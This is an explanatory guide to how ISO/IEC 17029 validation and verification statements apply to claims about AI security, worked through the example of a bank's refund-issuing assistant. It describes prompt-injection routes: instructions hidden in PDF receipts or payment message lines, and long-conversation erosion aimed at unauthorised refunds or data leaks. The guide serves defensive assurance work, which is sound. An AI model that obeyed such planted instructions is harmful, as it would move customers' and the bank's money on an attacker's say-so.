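# Validation and verification statements in AI security testing: what they certify and when to rely on them

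## What validation and verification statements are

A validation or verification statement is an assessor's signed declaration of whether evidence supports a claim. Companies already use such statements for claims about greenhouse gas emissions and environmental labels, and they can also be used for claims about an AI system, such as that it resists attack. Relying parties, who took no part in the testing, then use the statement to decide whether to buy, insure, permit or use the system.

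Suppose a supplier offers a bank a customer-service assistant that runs on a large language model the supplier licenses from another company. The assistant chats with customers, looks up their accounts and issues refunds without staff approving each one. The sales papers include a signed two-page document headed "Verification statement", in which the signatory declares that the assistant has undergone security testing. The bank has to decide how much to rely on that statement.

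### What AI security testing looks for

AI security testers simulate attacks on a system to find out which ones it withstands. The fullest public guidance is *AI security testing* by the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the software security non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). It treats this work as part of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Conventional penetration testing of servers and log-ins is separate, as is measuring whether an assistant answers questions correctly.

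The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which text planted in an AI system's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A customer could type the instructions into the chat, or hide them in a PDF receipt that the assistant reads while handling a complaint. Testers also try to make the assistant leak data, such as another customer's balance, or misuse its tools, such as by refunding a payment that nobody made. They also try to wear down its safeguards over a long conversation, since an assistant that refuses a request in the first message may give in by the tenth. OWASP AI Exchange advises testing long conversations separately, because resistance to a single message does not predict resistance over a whole session.

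These risks top OWASP's 2026 list for applications that use language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection came first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third. Prompt injection's first place reflects practitioners' judgement, and it would not make the top ten on a raw count of incidents. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it so hard that few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The case for excessive agency is firmer. OWASP (2026) checked its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a backer of the list, said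 the two agree most clearly on this risk.

For a bank whose assistant can move money, the third item matters as much as the first. OWASP advises assuming that an attacker will eventually get an instruction past the model, and limiting what the model can then do. If a tester counts successful injections but never checks the refund limits, the test leaves out the controls that limit the bank's losses.

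### Why the bank cannot easily check for itself

In principle, the bank could run these attacks itself. It would need people who know both machine learning and offensive security, which OWASP AI Exchange considers necessary for testing systems that act through tools. It would also need the assistant with exactly the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and the supplier controls most of those. Testing the hidden-text route may also require a special interface, so that the attack goes through the same path as a real customer's document.

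Test results also depend on chance. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to repeat each attack and report how often it works. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, a determined attacker can keep trying until it works, but a tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing it. Even after 100 independent tries, the probability of never seeing it succeed is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%.

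Reading the supplier's documentation is a poor substitute. In a 2025 survey by the financial-industry association ProSight (*Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models*), 70% of banks used third parties to develop, implement or validate models, and only 38% of respondents rated their vendors' technical descriptions as moderately good or better. The survey covered models of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to AI assistants, but the position is probably worse with language models. As Manoles (2026) points out, most traditional financial institutions rely on outside providers' foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies adapt), which adds another layer they cannot see into. A bank's supplier may itself know little about how another company trained the foundation model it uses.

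Regulators may still expect the bank to try. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* summarises guidelines that Singapore proposed in 2025, under which financial institutions would test third-party AI in their own use case and with their own data, and do extra testing where the vendor discloses too little. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that Singapore adopted the guidelines on 7 October 2026, with requirements taking effect in October 2027 and October 2028. So a supplier's statement can reduce the bank's work, though perhaps not remove it, and how much it does so depends on the kind of statement.

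### Claim, verification, validation and statement

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17029, *Conformity assessment* (2019), an international standard that sets requirements for bodies that validate and verify claims.

A **claim** is "information declared by the client", the client being whoever asks for the assessment. It can take the form of a report, a declaration, a project plan or a set of data, and it can concern a moment or a period. Under the standard it should also be clearly identifiable, and an assessor should be able to measure or evaluate it consistently against specified requirements. "The assistant has undergone security testing" does badly by that measure, since it would be true if one engineer had spent an afternoon typing rude messages. The supplier could make either of two better claims:

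- In September 2026 testers made 2,000 prompt-injection attempts against version 3.1 of the assistant, and 12 of them produced an unauthorised refund.
- Throughout 2027, in the bank's live chat service, fewer than 1 in 100 prompt-injection attempts will produce an unauthorised refund.

The claim about September calls for **verification**, which ISO/IEC define as confirming a claim, "through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Verification applies to events that have already occurred or results already obtained, and the assessor confirms that the claim about them is truthful. Here the assessor would check the test logs, recount the refunds and confirm that the testers tested version 3.1.

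The claim about 2027 calls for **validation**. The assessor again needs objective evidence, from real or simulated sources, but this time it must bear on "the requirements for a specific intended future use or application". Because there are no logs for 2027, the assessor judges whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind the forecast are reasonable. The assumptions here would include that next year's attackers resemble September's testers, that the supplier does not swap the underlying model, and that the bank gives the assistant no new tools. The assessor confirms only that the claim is plausible, so it can still turn out false even if the assessor was competent and honest.

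The bank mostly cares about 2027, but the September figures are much easier to confirm. A hurried reader can easily mistake a verification of the September claim for an assurance about 2027.

A **statement** is the assessor's declaration of the outcome of a validation or verification. Some sectors call it an opinion, a decision or a report. It can confirm the claim or decline to confirm it, with or without comments, and it reflects the situation only at the time of issue. The bank therefore cannot assume that a claim was confirmed just because a statement exists.

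Two further terms qualify what an assessor confirms. An error is *material* if it is significant enough to affect a relying party's decision. The bank would hardly care if the logs showed 13 unauthorised refunds instead of 12, but it would care if they showed 120. The *level of assurance*, such as limited or reasonable, is how much confidence in the claim the assessor's work is meant to give, and it determines how thoroughly the assessor checks the claim.

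Testing differs from validation and verification. A tester determines a characteristic of the assistant, such as its rate of unauthorised refunds, while an assessor confirms or declines to confirm what the supplier has declared about it. The assessor may use a laboratory's test report as an input, but under ISO/IEC 17029 the report is not what the assessor validates or verifies. Certification differs from both validation and verification because a certificate attests conformity for a defined period.

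### First, second and third parties

Who signed the bank's two pages? The standard sorts assessors by their relation to the claim.

| Assessor | Relation to the claim | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| First party | Belongs to the organisation that makes the claim | The supplier's own security department |
| Second party | Has a user interest in the claim | The bank's own security team |
| Third party | Is independent of the claimant and has no user interest in the claim | An outside testing firm that neither side controls |

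Which row applies depends on whose behalf the assessor acts on and who controls it, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000. A consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control counts as first party, even though the consultant is not on its staff. An outside firm that works on the bank's behalf and under its control counts as second party. The standard's examples of first parties include a product's investors and promoters. Its examples of second parties include consumer protection regulators, because they represent the interests of users.

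ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so an assessor paid by the supplier can still be independent. But the payment gives the assessor a reason to keep the supplier happy, and the 2019 ISO/IEC standard lists financial self-interest as a threat to impartiality, along with reviewing one's own work and being too familiar with the people under review.

**All three kinds of assessor may issue validation and verification statements under ISO/IEC 17029.** The word "verification" at the top of the bank's document is therefore no evidence that the assessor was independent. The document could meet the standard even if the supplier's own security department had verified the supplier's claim and signed the result. BBSQ's *DBNS ISO/IEC 17029:2019* (2022), the Bahamian standards bureau's draft adoption of the text, requires a second- or third-party assessor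 to have a legally enforceable agreement with its client, such as a contract. A first-party assessor needs only an internal agreement, such as a statement of work.

The bank can check its two pages against ISO/IEC 17029. Every statement must identify the assessor as first, second or third party, be labelled as a validation or a verification statement, and describe whether the supporting data were historical, projected or hypothetical. If any of these is missing, the pages don't meet the standard, whatever their heading.

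### Other meanings of the same words

Engineers use "verification and validation", or V&V, for steps in building and checking software, as does ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft technical specification numbered ISO/IEC 42119-3. In the draft, verification means checking an AI system against its specifications, and validation means determining whether it meets the needs of its users and of organisations. The draft covers formal methods (mathematical proof that a system has some property), simulation, and evaluation such as benchmarking, as complements to testing. To avoid confusion, it notes that ISO/IEC 17029 uses a similar phrase for a different audience and with a different scope. The specification is not yet final. It went back to committee in October 2025, and a second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reached the approval stage in February 2026.

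Engineers validate and verify the system itself, whereas an assessor under ISO/IEC 17029 examines a claim about it. The standard uses "validation" for claims about the future and "verification" for claims about the past. Engineers don't make that distinction, so a developer can "validate" an assistant entirely on last month's data. A supplier's V&V report may be careful and useful but still be an internal engineering record in which no assessor has confirmed anything for a relying party.

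Banks use "validation" in a third sense. In their risk departments, model validation has meant evaluating whether a model is conceptually sound and testing it against past data, as the US supervisory guidance SR 11-7 required. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an AI head at a large global bank rejects the idea of validating Microsoft's Copilot assistant: "You cannot validate a foundation model." That is at least arguable for validation under SR 11-7. The objection does not apply to validation under ISO/IEC 17029, because the assessor assesses one bounded claim about one use, such as refunds in the bank's chat service in 2027, and not the whole model.

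### How far the standard covers AI

ISO/IEC 17029 mentions artificial intelligence once in its introduction, in a list of "potential new applications" that also includes construction technology, medical devices and social responsibility. The current uses it lists are environmental, including greenhouse gas claims and product footprints. ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025, so the 2019 edition remains current.

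The standard leaves sector-specific details to a *programme*, the rules and procedures that assessors in a sector follow. A programme can be a law, a national standard or a private agreement between an assessor and its client. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), a set of guidelines for programmes, repeats that the assessor must work from a claim and under a programme. But the assessing body can own the programme. The supplier's security department could in theory write the rules, assess the assistant against them and issue the statement, as long as it met the standard's impartiality requirements and left the final decision to people who had not carried out the assessment.

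A reference to ISO/IEC 17029 shows the bank how the assessor is supposed to work. The bank has to ask for the programme and the claim to find out which attacks the testers tried, how many times they ran each one and what result counted as good enough.

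## How a claim about AI security becomes a signed statement

Under ISO/IEC 17029, an assessor takes seven steps from the supplier's first enquiry to a signed statement: pre-engagement, engagement, planning, execution, review, decision and issue. The bank sees only the statement, but pre-engagement probably matters most to it, because that is when the supplier and the assessor agree on what the assessor will check.

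### Pre-engagement: a claim someone can check

The supplier submits its proposed claim, the programme and requirements it wants to be judged by, and any reports and data it already has. The assessor checks whether it understands the claim, whether the requirements suit the claim, and whether it can get the evidence and competent people needed to judge it. Then, under ISO/IEC 17029, the assessor accepts or declines the work.

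If the claim is "our assistant is secure", the assessor should decline, since no amount of evidence could settle it. The assessor's staff can't simply write a better one either. ISO/IEC 17029 treats helping to establish a claim as consultancy, and staff who have done that may not assess the same claim until enough time has passed to protect their impartiality. They may explain in general terms what a requirement means, but the supplier has to do the drafting. Suppose it comes back with this:

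> Between 1 and 30 September 2026, a testing laboratory made 2,000 prompt-injection attempts against version 3.1 of the assistant, set up as in the bank's live chat service. Twelve attempts (0.6%) produced an unauthorised refund, which meets the requirement of fewer than 1%. The claim covers English text typed into the chat or hidden in PDF receipts. It does not cover images, other languages or leaks of customer data.

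The claim now includes a version, a test period, a requirement with a threshold, and boundaries, so the assessor can look for evidence that would prove it wrong. Two terms still need definitions. An "unauthorised refund" could be one the assistant promised in the chat or one the payment system paid. An "attempt" could be one message or one conversation. If the testers held 2,000 conversations of ten messages each, the same twelve refunds come to 0.6% of conversations but only 0.06% of messages. The bank should insist on counting conversations, because an attacker who gets a refund on the tenth message still gets the money.

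The scope of the claim needs as much care as its numbers, because the supplier chooses what to claim and can leave out the attacks its assistant handles worst. An assessor could truthfully confirm this claim even if the same attacks in Polish produced a refund every time.

### Where the requirements can come from

In this example, the bank and the supplier agreed on the 1% threshold themselves. For other parts of the assistant's security, they could use OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a public catalogue of 191 testable requirements. Its 12 chapters cover topics including training data, input validation, agents (AI systems that take actions through tools) and monitoring. OWASP released version 1.0 on 24 June 2026, according to *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026), a conference report by the security vendor Xygeni.

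OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 contains the baseline controls for every AI system. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, high-value targets and regulated industries, so a bank could reasonably ask for it.

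OWASP illustrates its numbering with requirement v1.0-C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys or tokens the assistant uses to identify itself to other systems, such as the one that pays refunds. Replacing them regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. An assessor could check the requirement by comparing the written schedule with the records of credential changes. But a schedule of once every ten years would satisfy the wording, so somebody has to add a maximum interval.

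That reference includes "v1.0" because requirement numbers can change. In a pre-release draft of the same chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, 9.4.3 covered tamper-evident audit logs and 9.4.4 covered credential rotation. Xygeni counts 514 requirements in 14 chapters for version 1.0, which doesn't match OWASP's own count and may come from an earlier draft. A supplier that claims to "meet AISVS" should therefore give the version and level, and preferably the requirement numbers.

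The draft also requires, at Level 1, that the software running an agent block privileged or irreversible actions, including financial transfers, until a person approves them. Beard reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a commentary from the assurance firm LRQA, that the released version also has requirements on human approval for high-impact actions. The bank's assistant issues refunds without anyone approving each one, so it would probably fail those requirements if refunds count as high-impact. The supplier's claim about prompt injection could still be true, because it doesn't cover approvals.

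### Why the assessor needs a programme

OWASP's catalogue sets out what a secure system should have. An assessor also needs to know how many records to check, which errors rule out confirming a claim and how to word the result. A programme settles these questions in advance, because two competent assessors who each set their own rules could reach opposite decisions from the same logs.

ISO/IEC's 2024 guidelines for programmes, ISO/IEC TS 17035, divide the content into scope, the competence and impartiality of assessors, the steps of the process, evidence gathering, and reporting. They build on an annex to ISO/IEC 17029 that lists what a programme should specify. For the refund claim, the programme might fix the following:

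- Claims give the share of whole conversations that end in an unauthorised payment, and the share must be below 1%.
- At least one member of the assessor's team has run prompt-injection tests.
- The assessor compares the original attack logs with the payment system's records.
- The materiality limit and the level of assurance are the same for every supplier.
- Missing logs, or a change of model in the middle of the test, prevent the assessor from issuing a statement.
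- Every statement uses the same wording, with an explanation of what readers may conclude from it.

### Materiality and level of assurance

Under ISO/IEC 17029, a misstatement can be material because of its size or its nature, and several small misstatements can be material together. In the refund example, eight refunds missing from the count would bring the total to 20 in 2,000, which is exactly 1%, and the assistant would no longer meet the requirement. A programme might set the limit at four missing refunds, to leave room for errors that the assessor doesn't find.

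An error in the number of attempts can matter just as much. If 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts timed out before reaching the assistant, the real rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The supplier would then have failed the requirement even though it counted the refunds correctly.

Some findings are material even if they occur only once. One refund of $50,000 from an assistant with a $100 limit would show that the limit doesn't work. It also matters whether the twelve successes were scattered flukes or one trick that worked all twelve times the testers used it. The average success rate is 0.6% either way, but an attacker who discovers the trick will use only that. A programme for security claims should probably treat any attack that works reliably as material, however little it adds to the average.

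How hard the assessor looks for such errors depends on the level of assurance, and ISO/IEC 17029 leaves the programme to define "limited" and "reasonable". Auditors use the same terms in their own assurance standard, *ISAE 3000 Revised* (2022). In their usage, reasonable assurance takes more work than limited assurance and ends in a positive opinion, such as "the claim is correct in all material respects". Limited assurance ends in a negative opinion, such as "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong". An assessor giving limited assurance will notice less because they examine less, even though their opinion can sound almost as reassuring.

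Suppose eight unauthorised refunds are hidden among the 1,988 attempts that the laboratory logged as failures. An assessor who checks a random sample of 50 has about an 82% chance of missing all eight, and one who checks 300 still has about a 27% chance. To give reasonable assurance, the assessor would do better to match all 2,000 attempts against the payment records, which a computer can do quickly.

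### Engagement and planning

Once the assessor accepts the work, it and the supplier sign an agreement that has to give the assessor access to the relevant documents, processes, records and staff. But the supplier can only give access to what it controls, and it licenses the underlying model from another company. If the assessor needs that company's records, the supplier has to get permission before signing, or the claim's boundaries have to exclude what those records cover.

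The assessor also takes responsibility for any outside input it accepts, including the laboratory's test report. It may hire another firm for part of the work if the programme allows this and the supplier consents, but it may not hand over the engagement, the decision or the issuing of the statement.

During planning, the assessor judges where the claim is most likely to be materially wrong and designs its evidence gathering to check those points. For the refund claim, these might be the count of attempts and the version tested. The assessor must give the supplier the plan and the names of the team members, so that the supplier can object to any of them. This is fair to the supplier, but it also gives a dishonest supplier time to alter its logs. An assessor can reduce that risk by asking the laboratory and the payment provider for their own copies.

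A supplier can also choose a threshold to suit its result if nobody fixed one before the test. For example, it might propose a limit of 1% if it knows its result is 0.6%, but 2% if the result is 1.5%. Publishing the method first makes this harder. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan of this kind, dated 4 March, more than ten weeks before testing was due to start on 18 May. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, posted the plan, but SecureIQLab alone is responsible for its content.

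SecureIQLab planned to test products that filter what goes into and comes out of AI applications, not assistants like the bank's. It calls this "validation", but under ISO/IEC 17029 it would be testing. The plan lists 32 scenarios, the vendors under consideration, the scoring, a two-week period for disputes and a publication date of 20 July. The laboratory funds its own test and sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing.

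Eight of the scenarios check whether a product blocks harmless requests, such as a question containing a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card number. The supplier's claim doesn't include a similar check, so an assistant that refused every refund would pass with a perfect score. A better programme would also require the assistant to pay most legitimate refunds.

The scoring is a less helpful model for a claim. A product earns 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging, 25% for logging it without blocking, and nothing for doing neither. Before any weighting, a product that blocks everything and logs nothing averages 75%. So does one that blocks and logs two of every three attacks and only logs the third. A bank that saw only the average could not tell the two products apart. SecureIQLab also promises weighted scores and repeated runs, but its plan doesn't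 give the weights or the number of runs.

### Execution, review and decision

During execution, the assessor collects evidence from the original data and traces it through every later calculation. Suppose the payment records show 14 unauthorised refunds but the logs show only 12, because the test software recorded two pending refunds as failures. Correcting the count raises the rate to 0.7%. The difference of two refunds is a misstatement, but it isn't material because it is below the limit of four. The assessor then writes up its conclusion and drafts a statement.

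The assessor can revise its plan, but it must record the reasons and tell the supplier. It has no duty to tell the bank. If the assessor ran short of time and dropped the check on hidden text in receipts, the bank would find out only from the scope in the final statement, and only if the assessor had updated that scope.

People who took no part in the execution then review the file. They check that the team did everything the agreement and programme required and resolved any significant findings, and that the evidence is sufficient. Unless the programme forbids it, reviewers may have helped to plan the work, and those who did could overlook a flaw in their own plan. Reviewers also need enough technical knowledge to notice, for instance, that all 2,000 attempts were variations on one prompt.

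The people who decide whether to confirm the claim also take no part in the execution. The programme determines whether a statement follows. If none does, the assessor has to tell the client, but ISO/IEC 17029 doesn't require it to tell anyone else. A supplier could therefore fail with one assessor, try another and show the bank only the success. SecureIQLab's plan addresses a similar problem by listing a vendor that withdraws after testing as "Tested, not published" in the results. The bank has no such list, so it should ask the supplier whether another assessor has declined to confirm the claim.

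### A specimen statement

For the refund claim, a statement could read as follows. The companies and the programme are invented.

| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Type, number and date | Verification statement 2026-041, issued 16 November 2026 |
| Client | Supplier Ltd |
| Assessor | Example Assurance Ltd, 1 Sample Street (third party) |
| Claim and period | From 1 to 30 September 2026, 12 of 2,000 prompt-injection attempts against version 3.1 of the assistant produced an unauthorised refund |
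| Objective and scope | To determine whether the claim is materially correct, for English text in the chat and in PDF receipts |
| Supporting data | Historical |
| Programme and requirement | Refund Assistant Programme, edition 1, 3 August 2026: fewer than 1% of attempts produce an unauthorised refund |
| Decision | Claim confirmed with reasonable assurance; materiality limit of four refunds |
| Open finding | Payment records show 14 unauthorised refunds. The client has not corrected the claim |

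ISO/IEC 17029 requires every part except the last, and whether that one is required depends on the programme. Without that row, the bank would keep quoting 0.6% even though the assessor found 0.7%. The difference is harmless here, but if a programme lets assessors leave out open findings, worse ones could go unreported.

A supplier may also present a document that looks similar but contains no decision. According to the 2024 guidelines, a client can ask an assessor to carry out agreed procedures and report the findings without giving an opinion on whether the claim is true. The bank would then have to draw its own conclusion.

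New facts can also emerge after the statement is signed, such as a flaw in the laboratory's test software. The assessor must then tell the client and consider revising or withdrawing the statement. It may also warn others who rely on the statement, but doesn't have to. Unless the programme provides otherwise, the assessor must give the statement's current status to anyone who asks, so the bank should ask for it before signing a contract.

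### Is there an accredited programme for AI security claims?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no accreditation programme specifically for assessors of AI security claims. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial, and two American accreditation bodies offer it under ISO/IEC 17029. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17029* notes that assessors need a programme for their sector, but names none for AI. ANAB's AI accreditations are for organisations that certify people or that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The examples in A2LA's *ISO/IEC 17029 Validation and Verification Accreditation Program* are greenhouse gas emissions, environmental information, sustainability and carbon markets. Other countries have their own accreditation bodies, so a programme could exist elsewhere. If a statement carries an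 accreditation symbol, the bank can look up the assessor in the accreditation body's directory to check whether its accreditation covers AI security claims.

Singapore has come closest. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* accredits firms that test generative AI applications, free of charge and for 12 months at a time. The foundation announced the first accredited firms in *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It judges firms' technical competence against guidelines such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and reviews their finances and track record. This would help the bank choose a laboratory, but the foundation accredits firms to test systems, not to confirm suppliers' claims under ISO/IEC 17029. It also warns that the accredited assessments don't cover later changes, differences in deployment or risks from integration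 with third-party systems. These are large exclusions for an assistant that runs on another company's model and pays out through the bank's own systems.

Singapore has also proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The standard is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable. A future programme could adopt it as a test method, but would still have to set its own thresholds, materiality limits and levels of assurance.

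## What a statement certifies and how it differs from a certificate

The specimen statement confirms one claim about version 3.1 of the assistant, within stated boundaries, against one requirement, at a stated level of assurance and on a stated date. A salesperson will probably shorten this to "independently verified as secure", which drops every limit that matters to the bank.

### What a confirmed claim leaves open

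The statement leaves at least four things open:

- Attacks nobody tried. When the assistant looks up an account, it may read the message line of an incoming transfer. Anyone can write to that line by sending the customer one cent, and the September testers never used it.
- Other versions. Version 3.2 may resist attacks better or worse than 3.1.
- Other uses. If the bank moves the assistant to its mortgage department, the refund rate says little about whether it would leak applicants' payslips.
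- Overall safety. The assistant could resist every attack and still give customers the wrong overdraft fee.

The assessor also hasn't decided that the result is good enough for the bank. At the 0.7% success rate the assessor found in the payment records, an attacker who automates 1,000 attempts a day would get about seven refunds. With a limit of $100 per refund, the bank could lose about $700 a day even though the assistant meets its requirement.

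### One-off statements and lasting certificates

ISO/IEC's guidelines for programmes describe a statement as normally a one-off attestation with no period of validity, so the bank has no expiry date to help it judge whether the statement is still current. If the assessor verifies another claim in 2027, that is a new assessment and does not keep the 2026 statement current.

A certifier grants a certificate for a set period and can usually withdraw it early. Many certifiers also return for surveillance audits, which are shorter checks that the holder still conforms. For some purposes, this makes a certificate the stronger document. But the certificates that AI suppliers hold mostly concern procedures and controls, and a supplier can follow good procedures and still sell an assistant that pays out to attackers. A verification statement can give the bank a measured result for the assistant itself,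 though only for a past month.

### The documents a buyer may see

Besides a test report or a statement, the supplier might show the bank one of five other documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. SOC 2 is an American type of report in which accountants examine a service company's controls. HITRUST, an American security certification organisation, and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, each run a scheme for AI security. AIUC-1 is the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents.

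| Document | What it concerns | Who assesses | Does anyone attack the system? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | The system's response to chosen attacks | A laboratory or in-house team | Yes | No set period; describes the test dates |
| Verification statement | A claim about past results or events | A first, second or third party | Only if the claim is about an attack test, and then usually the testers, not the assessor | No set period; reflects the date of issue |
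| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's AI management system | A certification body | Not required | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls | A licensed accounting firm | Not required | No set period; covers one date or a past period |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Security controls for a deployed AI system | An outside assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews | The supplier does; the assessor checks the reports | One year, or two if attached to HITRUST's two-year security certification |
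| CSA STAR for AI | Security controls for an AI service | Level 1: the supplier. Level 2: an outside auditor | Apparently not as part of the audit | Level 2 presumably follows the underlying certificate or report |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC tests; an outside auditor judges | Yes | 12 months, with new tests at least every three |

The bank would learn least about refunds from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the SOC 2 report. According to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co, accredited bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 much as they do against ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard. Their auditors look at how the supplier governs its AI. HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* argues that governance does not prove an AI system secure. HITRUST sells a competing certificate,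 but the argument is sound because a supplier can document who approved the assistant without knowing how often it obeys a planted instruction. A SOC 2 report might show that only authorised staff can change the assistant's code without mentioning prompt injection.

#### HITRUST

HITRUST's scheme is more specific to AI. Its specification has up to 44 AI security requirements, and one requires the supplier to test its system against AI-specific threats, for example by red teaming. The supplier must do this before it deploys a new model or significantly changes the infrastructure, and at least once a year. HITRUST suggests that the outside assessor check this by reading a sample of the supplier's test reports. A report could therefore be nearly a year old when the assessor reads it, and nearly two years old when a one-year certificate expires. HITRUST also tolerates some deficiencies, so the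 certificate alone doesn't prove that the supplier fully met the testing requirement.

In a sample certification letter for an invented company, HITRUST (2025) describes how the assessor interviews staff, inspects evidence such as logs and access lists, observes, and optionally repeats some controls. The letter also lists the platform, buildings and outside services that the assessment covered. The bank should read that list closely, because a supplier may exclude controls that another company performs for it. If the supplier excluded those performed by its language model provider, the certificate would provide little evidence about the controls around that model.

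#### CSA STAR for AI

The name "STAR for AI" covers very different amounts of checking. At Level 1, the supplier answers a questionnaire about its own controls, and no outsider audits the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* still lists a "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" that suppliers can obtain. A supplier can also earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge, for which software scores the questionnaire against the Alliance's benchmarks, but this scoring does not validate a claim in the ISO/IEC 17029 sense.

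Level 2 adds an outside audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* offers four routes, based on ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2. On each route the supplier's questionnaire must also pass the automated scoring.

The way Level 2 is checked has changed since its launch on 20 November 2025. At first, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), the supplier needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but answered the questions about AI security controls itself. It could answer "yes" to a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them. Certification bodies now assess the AI controls as part of their audit, under the Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), published in March. The companion *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification*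 (2026) provides a scale for scoring how well an organisation manages those controls.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) now requires the auditor to submit the certification too. Two suppliers could have obtained "Level 2" within a year of each other, one with an outside audit of its AI controls and one without. The bank should ask each supplier when it obtained Level 2 and by which route.

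#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the bank wants because testers attack the agent before the certificate is issued. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, describes testing with thousands of adversarial prompts, as well as an auditor's review of production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits the operational controls. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's glossary entry, the certificate lasts 12 months and needs new technical tests at least every three months to stay in force.

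These companies all have a commercial interest in the scheme. According to Schellman, another auditor, AIUC first helps the client fix gaps and then runs the technical tests, after which the independent auditor judges conformity. AIUC is therefore testing a system it helped to improve, which threatens its impartiality. The separate auditor reduces this problem but may depend on AIUC's test results. The bank should ask for those results anyway, because it can't tell from a pass whether the testers tried to obtain refunds.

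### Why a test of the model doesn't cover the application

The most common mistake about scope is probably to treat a test of the base model as a test of the application built on it. Suppose the base model's developer reports that the model resisted 99.9% of prompt-injection attempts. If the testers used a plain chat window, the worst the model could do was write something it shouldn't. The supplier then added instructions, customer records, a PDF reader and a refund tool. Attackers could now hide prompts in PDFs and try to use the refund tool to steal money.

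An assistant with strict refund limits and a good filter on receipts may instead be safer than the bare model. In either case, the bank can't work out the assistant's refund rate from the model's 99.9%.

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), an international non-governmental organisation, wrote a standard for testing applications separately. WDTA's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024), numbered AI-STR-01, calls for security testing of every downstream application, "even if the base GenAI model was thoroughly tested" beforehand. It divides an application into layers and sets out tests for each. For the bank's assistant, the most relevant tests concern:

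- the templates that combine the supplier's instructions with a customer's message
- calls to outside services, such as the payment system
- the choice and use of tools, and excessive agency
- what the software does with the model's answers
- access rights, monitoring and incident response once the assistant is live

The standard covers how to choose a base model but leaves detailed security tests of the model to a separate document. A supplier could meet AI-STR-01 with a model whose own security nobody has tested in depth. Because the standard dates from April 2024, testers would need to add newer attacks, particularly against assistants that act through tools. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US standards institute NIST, which suggests the case for testing applications separately isn't controversial among model makers.

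WDTA accepts that a supplier may not be able to test components it gets from other companies. It recommends having outside experts audit governance, processes and procedures instead. That is a reasonable fallback, but an audit of the model maker's procedures can't measure how often the model follows instructions hidden in a receipt.

HITRUST makes a similar distinction in its certification rules. For 25 of the 44 requirements, a supplier can fully or partly "inherit" results from its AI provider, which means reusing what an assessor has already confirmed there. It can't inherit the security testing, so the supplier and its AI provider must each test separately.

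*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. It uses the term "abstraction error" for a wider class of mistakes, in which an assessor examines a part or a simplified version of something and draws a conclusion about the whole. Testing the application alone can lead to the same error. The assistant may do well in September's tests even though any of the supplier's engineers can rewrite its instructions in the live service without review. An assessor has to look at the supplier's organisation to find that out, and audits of procedures are useful for this.

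### How a statement goes stale

A true statement about September stays true, but the bank's reason for expecting the same result later can weaken in at least three ways.

The company that makes the underlying model may update it while the supplier still calls its own product version 3.1. The bank would see the same version number as in the statement and assume that nothing had changed. A careful claim would therefore identify the underlying model as well as the assistant.

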